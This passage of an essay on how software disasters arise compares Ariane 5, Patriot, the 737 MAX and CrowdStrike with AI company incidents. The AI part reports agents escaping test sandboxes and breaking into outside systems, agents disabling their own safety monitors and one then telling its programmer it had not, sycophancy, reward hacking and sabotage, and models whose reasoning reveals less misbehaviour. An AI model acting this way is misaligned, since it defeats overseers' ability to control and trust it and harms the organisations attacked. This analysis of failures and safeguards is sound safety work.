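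shift = speed × clock error

The figures below imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the computer would be looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

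The designers had expected the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and to run for only a few hours at each site. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

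A well-run project could have had the same fault and still kept the battery working. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a warning to restart it every eight hours would have been enough.

It is less certain that this would have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents did not support the Army project manager's assessment that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds. The fault was enough to stop the battery from engaging the missile, but a working battery might have fired and missed.

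### The first Ariane 5 flight

Europe's uncrewed Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

Part of this software lined up the rocket's navigation equipment before launch. The calculation was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because this had let the older rocket restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which Ariane 5 did not need to do. Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed five times as fast as the older rocket, so one number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the program could store for it. The navigation computer then shut itself down, as its specification required.

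The rocket had a second navigation computer, but it ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn the rocket had not made.

Engineers had noticed that seven values might cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed the other three would stay within safe limits, and on Ariane 4 they did. The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification, so the supplier did not test the equipment for it. In 1992 the project also decided to simulate the navigation computers in its main system tests instead of using the real ones. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons for this were technically valid but thought the decision risky.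 Testing with the real computers could have revealed the fault.

This case supports the single-error argument best of the five, because the project was not generally careless. The board praised the quality of its engineering and noted that reviewers on a programme of this size deal with thousands of problems. If there had been 5,000 problems, each able to destroy the rocket, and reviewers had caught all but one, they would have caught 99.98% of them and still lost the rocket.

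Once Ariane 5 was in the air, nothing could make up for the error. Before launch, the team could have prevented the failure without any new science by turning off the useless calculation, protecting the number, testing the real equipment or programming the computer to keep sending its best estimate instead of shutting down. The board thought the shutdown rule came from a habit of preparing only for random hardware failures, for which a second computer is a sensible remedy. The mistaken belief that software was correct until somebody showed otherwise affected several checks at once. Many people on a good project can evidently share such a belief.

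### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines affected its stability.

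The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft. Two sensors measured the angle at which air met the wing, but the MCAS software relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The error was mainly in the specification, because the software did what Boeing had designed it to do.

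Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether one bad sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In March 2016 managers approved a change that let MCAS act at lower speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

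Another check, an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, and most airlines did not know this. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if pilots moving from the previous model needed simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options for 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The FAA was also poorly placed to object, because by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

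The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem but landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. A crew could therefore survive a false reading if somebody knew what to do, but Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

A well-run project would have compared the two sensors, or at least told pilots about the system that might counteract their control of the plane. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of systemic failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the crashes did not result from a single failure or technical mistake. But both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. If so, a project can follow the rules and still need much more care.

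### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The company published its own root cause analysis in August.

CrowdStrike had defined a type of update with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The July update required the program to check that field. When it tried to read the missing value, it reached a part of the computer's memory it should not have used and crashed Windows.

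Programmers could have compared the two numbers when they built the program, or stopped it from reading past the last value. Testers had tried the new type of update, but only with a last field that accepted anything. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved the update because the people who wrote the validator had assumed that the program would supply 21 values. The update type depended on the same false assumption, much as Ariane's two computers shared one.

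CrowdStrike then sent the update to everyone at once. Software companies already knew how to send an update to a few computers first, wait, and send it to more only if those kept working. With that precaution, the same fault might have crashed a few thousand machines. It crashed millions because CrowdStrike also failed to release the update in stages.

### Ding's theory of how software causes accidents

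The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that researchers usually start too late when they explain military accidents, because both the theory of normal accidents and the research on high-reliability organisations concentrate on what happens once a system is in use. By then, officials and contractors have made many of the decisions that affect safety. One study of military aviation accidents found that 70% to 90% of decisions relevant to safety were made during early design.

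The US military has usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end. Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. The controls may confuse people, developers may never learn how soldiers will actually use the system, and problems that testers find may go unfixed because changing the design so late is expensive. The alternative is to build the software in short rounds and show it to users in each one.

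Ding uses the Patriot failure at Dhahran to illustrate his theory. He argues it was not a normal accident, because engineers understood the fault and had a correction. He also thinks the Army could not have prevented it by improving its own culture and structure, because it resulted from a disconnect between the soldiers and the contractor, Raytheon.

The first point is convincing, but the second does not fit GAO's account very well. The Army's project office had the Israeli data, failed to calculate a safe running time and sent the vague warning. American commanders had decided not to use portable data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. The Army could have prevented the failure by paying closer attention to signs of trouble, without changing how it bought software. The project office changed the software six times during the conflict as it learned more about Scuds,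 which looks more like development in short rounds than a waterfall. Ding is right that the developers did not know how long soldiers would run the batteries, but the Army had a chance to correct that misunderstanding once the war began and only partly took it.

Ding's main Patriot case is stronger. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. A battery also locked on to another American aircraft, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar. These three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Training exercises had already shown that the system was bad at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was puzzled that nobody had fixed this. Ding's explanation is that Raytheon didn't test how well soldiers could cope with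 the system until its basic design was finished. During the war, crews had about a minute to decide whether the computer was wrong.

Even there, the evidence is mixed. One of the aircraft may have been shot down because of false tracks that appeared when several Patriot radars worked close together, and Ding accepts that this fits the theory of normal accidents better. The crews were also inexperienced and trusted the computer too much, as a researcher of high-reliability organisations might expect.

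The other accidents he describes have similar mixtures of causes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after its crew reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. An engineer had urged the contractor to show on the screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The managers refused and had some good reasons, including the limited space and the danger of showing the crew too much. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering confused the crew, but they were also tired and poorly trained.

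For contrast, Ding describes the software that helped the US Air Force plan the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. An Air Force team had developed it in short rounds with its users. When it struggled to handle the growing number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The quick fix is encouraging, but a single 17-day operation cannot show that the method prevents accidents. A planning error was also less dangerous than a Patriot error, which could shoot down a plane, because it might send a plane to the wrong airport.

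Ding's account is most useful as an addition to the other theories. It explains how operators can end up with a system that even a good crew would struggle to use safely. It also affects what counts as a whole project failing, because an early decision about who may comment on a design, and when, can weaken every later check, even if competent people carry it out.

### What investigators look for

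The reports on the *Vincennes* show how much an investigation's findings depend on what the investigators examine. The Pentagon's 153-page report mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA, which developed the ship's combat system. According to Ding, military investigators often avoid the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Ding examined procurement and found problems there. Both accounts could be true, because investigators tend to emphasise the necessary conditions that fall within their subject or that they have the power to change.

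The same caution applies to the 737 MAX. The House committee wanted to help Congress write new laws, so it had good reason to look for weaknesses in regulation, and its staff had about 600,000 pages of records to search. Knowing that a sensor had failed, they could recognise the 2015 email about that sensor as an important warning. Before the crashes, it was one concern among many, and some of the others presumably came to nothing. Boeing had less excuse for ignoring its test pilot's result, because its own engineers had called that result catastrophic and repeated it in six internal documents.

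Evidence gathered before an accident is less likely to be distorted by hindsight. Government auditors had finished their interviews about weaknesses in tests of the *Vincennes*'s combat system by March 1988, four months before the ship shot down the airliner. They found that crews could often guess when a test threat would appear and from where. But the auditors also examined five other weapons systems. To learn how dangerous weak testing is, we would need to know what happened to all six systems and to many more.

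Weak testing may be common enough that we would find it in almost any project. Suppose 90% of large software projects test badly. If we picked five at random, the chance that all five tested badly would be:

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

Finding bad testing in five disasters would then tell us very little about what causes disasters. If only 30% of projects tested badly, the chance would be:

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

Bad testing is probably not rare in software projects, though nobody has the true figure, so finding it in all five disasters is less striking than it would otherwise be. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes recurring problems with requirements across American defence projects and often flawed approaches to testing. Some projects left out tests of the complete system, as Ariane's engineers partly did. The auditors connected these problems with delays, higher costs and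 poor performance. An upgrade to the Cheyenne Mountain command centre was expected to be eight years late.

Successes are even harder to count. Ariane's reviewers caught thousands of problems, but no well-known report describes them. After a frightening flight the day before the Lion Air crash, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft, so the next crew did not learn about the one thing that might have helped them. The students' blown fuses in Chicago also seemed unimportant until people knew about the deaths in Texas.

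Companies may also hide what they know. Leveson and Turner note that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes it hard to learn about serious engineering mistakes, and that formal investigations usually follow only major accidents. Even the Therac-25 never had an official investigation, so Leveson had only partial information for *Medical Devices* about how AECL developed the software and managed the project.

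This selection can mislead both sides. Most bugs cause no disaster, so someone who collects famous ones will overestimate how often bugs do. Collecting official reports may also lead someone to overestimate how often a disaster needs a badly run organisation, because investigators with enough time can find bad decisions almost anywhere. We cannot estimate from these five cases what share of faults get through a good project, or how likely a project with weak checks is to have a catastrophe.

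The investigations are much better evidence about what had to go wrong for each accident to happen. The Ariane investigators reproduced the failure by putting the rocket's real flight data into a simulation, so their explanation does not depend on comparing Ariane with other projects. The Therac-20 shows what the Tyler error did when independent circuits were in place. The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could survive the sensor failure. Evidence like this lets us say with some confidence that a particular bug and a particular missing check were both necessary. In all five cases, a precaution that engineers already understood would probably have prevented the failure or made it much smaller.

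That favours the view that software disasters need more than one error, but it is weaker support for the view that a whole organisation has to fail badly. Boeing and AECL made many serious mistakes, but Ariane's engineers were mostly good at their work, and the Army fixed the error in the Patriot's clock within days of learning about it. A competent group can still lose a rocket because several people share one false belief, or deliver a fix a day too late.

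### Harm that people could stop

The harm in all five cases had limits. A Therac-25 could injure only the person on the treatment table, and a faulty 737 MAX could not make other aircraft crash. CrowdStrike's mistake spread much further, but the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and technicians could repair the computers. About 99% of the Windows machines belonging to CrowdStrike's customers were working again within ten days or so.

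People could also learn from these failures, and none of the machines could hide its fault or resist repair. Searchers found both of Ariane's navigation computers near the launch pad, and engineers read the record of the failure from their memory. The Army sent corrected software to its other Patriot batteries. AECL eventually added hardware protection to the Therac-25.

Even so, correction was often slow. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. AECL did not understand what was wrong until after several overdoses. Both organisations learned from repeated accidents, which would not be possible if the first error were unrecoverable.

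## What failures at AI companies show

Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published accounts of several of their own failures, some nearly as detailed as crash investigation reports. None of these failures was a catastrophe. At worst, people got bad advice, or AI models broke into other organisations' computers. But the faults were in AI models and the software around them, and these companies are among the most likely to build something more dangerous. Their accounts are therefore more direct evidence about AI than the history of rockets or radiation machines.

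### Faults that reached users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

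The company has not blamed any coding mistake, so this looks more like a specification error than a bug. It also partly resembles Perrow's normal accidents, because the harm came from a combination that nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of information that had caused trouble in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. The company noticed the problem within three days and then went back to the older version.

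xAI's failure in July 2025 started with a change to ordinary code. Its chatbot Grok, which answers people on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which accidentally brought back some discarded instructions on how to interpret users' posts. Staff saw bad responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, which means until about three in the afternoon, so at least three hours passed between the first sign of trouble and the shutdown.

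Anthropic had three bugs at once in August and September 2025, none of them in the Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

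The third arose when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for an error that sometimes excluded the most probable next word from Claude's options. They removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a change, then releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its answers still scored well. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users noticed the problems before the company did, but their complaints were hard to interpret because each bug caused different symptoms on different machines. The case fits the view that some faults always get past good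 engineers, though Anthropic could repair these in a few weeks.

### Tests that were not sealed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The test was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

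OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several errors, and it is hard to pick out one that started the incident. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating, and they had learned to keep going when a task looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The software around the test also had security flaws that nobody knew about.

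People at OpenAI had several chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages the other team had seen, or did not understand their importance. Before Three Mile Island, the information in the Babcock and Wilcox memo also failed to reach the people who needed it.

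Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, later said that OpenAI's staff had not realised until then that their models were loose again (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI has since tested what some of the missing checks would have done. Using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had improved them with hindsight, so the version available in July might have done worse. The results still suggest that the accident needed several failures and that a more careful project could have prevented it.

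But several of those failures had a common cause. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it tested them without the safeguards it uses for released models. It also had not extended its monitors to these tests. Both choices were reasonable only if the test environment was sealed.

Anthropic had made the same assumption. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had left the connection open. In one incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems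 before a public software registry removed it.

The initial error here was a single misconfiguration, and Anthropic later admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence. The model's own judgement might have been a second. One older model realised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Another suspected that its target was real, then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. The newest stopped once it realised that its target was real, but by then it had broken into a company's application. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

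Reading a sample of the records would probably not have caught this. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have needed to pick about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Even Anthropic's full search missed a set of records in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic reports that in August it found a fourth incident in those records, which had happened in January.

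Meta also had an incident and also blamed Irregular for wrongly giving a model internet access. Anthropic said its three cases involved the same misconfiguration. Hiring an outside tester is a standard way to get an independent check, but if two competitors hire the same tester, its mistake can affect both. Irregular said it had resolved the problems and was working on new standards for such tests.

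OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its agents broke into or interfered with US government websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### Agents that turned off their monitors

OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents partly by adding more monitoring. In October it disclosed that two of its agents had weakened that monitoring while doing routine programming for its staff. On 3 October, an agent told not to send workplace messages applied that instruction to security alerts and turned them off. In a case dated 6 October, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told the programmer that it had not. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI did not class either incident among its most severe.

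OpenAI's agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too eager to finish the job. The company is also testing whether its models tend to avoid being watched, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

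Whichever explanation is right, a monitor that an agent can remove while editing a program depends on the good behaviour of the agent it is meant to watch. Leveson gave much the same warning about the Therac-25, that software often controls the backups meant to protect people from software. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI is now making the monitors harder to disable.

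### How long the failures lasted

Five of these cases have dates precise enough to compare.

| Failure | Began | Stopped, or repair began | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok using discarded instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o flattering users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude requests going to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
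| OpenAI agents exchanging unauthorised messages | 12 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 68 days, with a short break |
| Claude models reaching real systems during tests | January 2026 | 23 July 2026 | About 6 months |

The two longest failures happened during training or tests, where few people were looking. Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, and anyone can read what Grok posts, so people soon notice a serious fault in a released product. This is a problem for developers who hope to catch a dangerous fault before release, because release has been one of the better ways to find faults.

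In all five cases, people had plenty of time to respond. The agents in the OpenAI test were trying to get a better score, and they stopped when the company shut the test down. If a system could do permanent damage within hours, even the 16 hours that Grok ran would be too long.

### Mistakes in training

Companies have also disclosed errors in how they trained their models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what the chain of thought says, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Developers therefore try to keep this text away from whatever calculates the reward.

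Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Anthropic blames misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time.

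Redwood Research did not treat the mistake as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic was not relying much on the chain of thought to argue that its models were safe. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI turned out to have made the same kind of mistake with some of its models. OpenAI's report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less revealing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

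An error like this can weaken a check without anyone noticing, though it does not make a model dangerous by itself. It would simultaneously weaken every monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Two companies that considered the precaution important failed to apply it consistently, which suggests that good intentions are not enough to keep a complicated training system working as planned.

Other errors involved environments, which are the tasks on which models practise and the software that runs and scores them. A badly made environment may give a high score to a model that cheats, or it may be impossible to solve honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments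 it was using. An automated monitor had already flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### Whether a narrow error can have wide effects

Several experiments suggest that when a model learns to cheat on a few programming tasks, it can also start to misbehave in ways that go far beyond programming.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and in some it said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

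The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither kind of training had this effect. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant harming somebody who trusted it, and the model apparently learned something general from this about how to behave. In another version of the experiment, the model behaved badly only when the question contained a certain trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

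Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on data such as bad medical advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

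MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to how a company trains its models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training. When they later asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the bad behaviour from spreading beyond those tasks. The model still cheated but no longer seemed to connect cheating with being harmful in general.

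In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger test. It trained a model about the size of its Opus products on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when this appeared to offer a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released behaved as badly.

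These results support one premise of the single-error argument, that a fault can change a model's aims without making it less capable. They also suggest that Loosemore's thousands of independent constraints may offer less protection, since training on one narrow subject changed the model's answers on many others. A developer who found a flaw in one set of programming exercises could not assume that the flaw affected only programming.

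The experiments are much weaker evidence that one small mistake would be enough, because the researchers concentrated the bad material on purpose. All 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' examples were bad, and Anthropic chose its 80 environments because they were flawed. Anthropic's ordinary training mixed flawed environments with many more sound ones, and its released models did not misbehave as badly. Most of the damaged models were also easy to recognise, because they gave alarming answers to simple questions.

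Developers can screen training data, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful data can pass the screening.

### Whether these are the careful projects the sceptics expect

The sceptics' argument assumes a large organisation that analyses its risks and checks its work. The leading AI companies have many capable staff and plenty of money, and they publish safety frameworks. A framework usually names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and sets out the precautions the company will take if a model has them.

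Such a framework protects people mainly from the dangers it lists. In April 2025, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release. In 2026, precautions were strongest for models that the public could use, but the break-ins happened during tests. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and it later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations.

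Outside assessors have rated AI companies' safety efforts poorly. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The best overall mark was Anthropic's C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep AI from threatening humanity's survival. The grades come from an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and they predate the changes the companies made in 2026. But MIRI's reliability engineer, who comes from the oil industry, also judged the companies' frameworks grossly inadequate by the standards of mature industries.

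The engineer's most specific complaint is that no major AI company they knew of had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk as of December 2025. Most companies in other industries keep such figures private too, so AI companies may have made estimates without publishing them. NASA, however, states a limit of a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. Because NASA's limit is a number, outsiders can see that spaceflight does not meet it, but nobody can check an AI company's promise to keep risk "acceptable" in the same way.

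The companies also decide much of what the public learns about their mistakes. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents. But these rules are aimed at severe harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like OpenAI's.

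One case became public only because outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI had known for weeks and said it had kept quiet because the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company added that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. The number of similar incidents is itself important, even if OpenAI's reason was sincere. Sagan's nuclear officers also reported less than they knew, and their superiors went on thinking the procedures worked.

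METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases. The count also makes more open companies look worse than those that publish nothing.

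Code review is the check that the sceptics mention most often, and AI could strain it by writing code faster than people can read it. If a firm uses AI to go from 1,000 code changes a month to 2,000 and still has to undo 2% of them, its reviewers seem as reliable as before, but the number of bad changes has risen from 20 to 40. The 2% also excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones that matter for the single-error argument.

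These companies look more careful than a reckless start-up but less careful than a nuclear power plant is supposed to be. They have most of the parts of a safety system, but in 2026 they were adding important ones after an accident had shown they were needed. We would expect this from Barkett and colleagues' mechanisms of drift, although most industries have also learned this way. This record gives people who think a catastrophe would need a whole project to fail a reason to put the chance of such a failure higher than the sceptics usually do.

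### Checks that worked

Companies rarely publish detailed reports about accidents they avoided, but they have described some checks that worked. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, corrected the environments and restarted from an earlier copy. People who favour a controlled ascent have this kind of repair in mind, and it worked because the model could not yet resist or hide.

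OpenAI seems to have learned from GPT-4o's sycophancy. In 2025 it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if other measures looked good. Engadget reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because internal tests had found more deception than in earlier models. Giving up a planned product is expensive, so the cancellation is better evidence of a working check than any written policy.

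Both companies also paused some work after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had been free to let the test continue. The new rule reverses the burden of proof, as safety researchers recommend. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a system that blocks a model's escape attempts before they take effect. It then searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environment to reach outside systems.

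Automatic monitors can also find problems that people miss. OpenAI has used one of its models to review tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work. AINews reports that the model identified every incident that employees had reported, along with others that would have gone unnoticed. This is impressive, but the result does not account for misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed.

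Newer models may also be better behaved. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If the warnings depended partly on reading that reasoning, some of the drop may be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.
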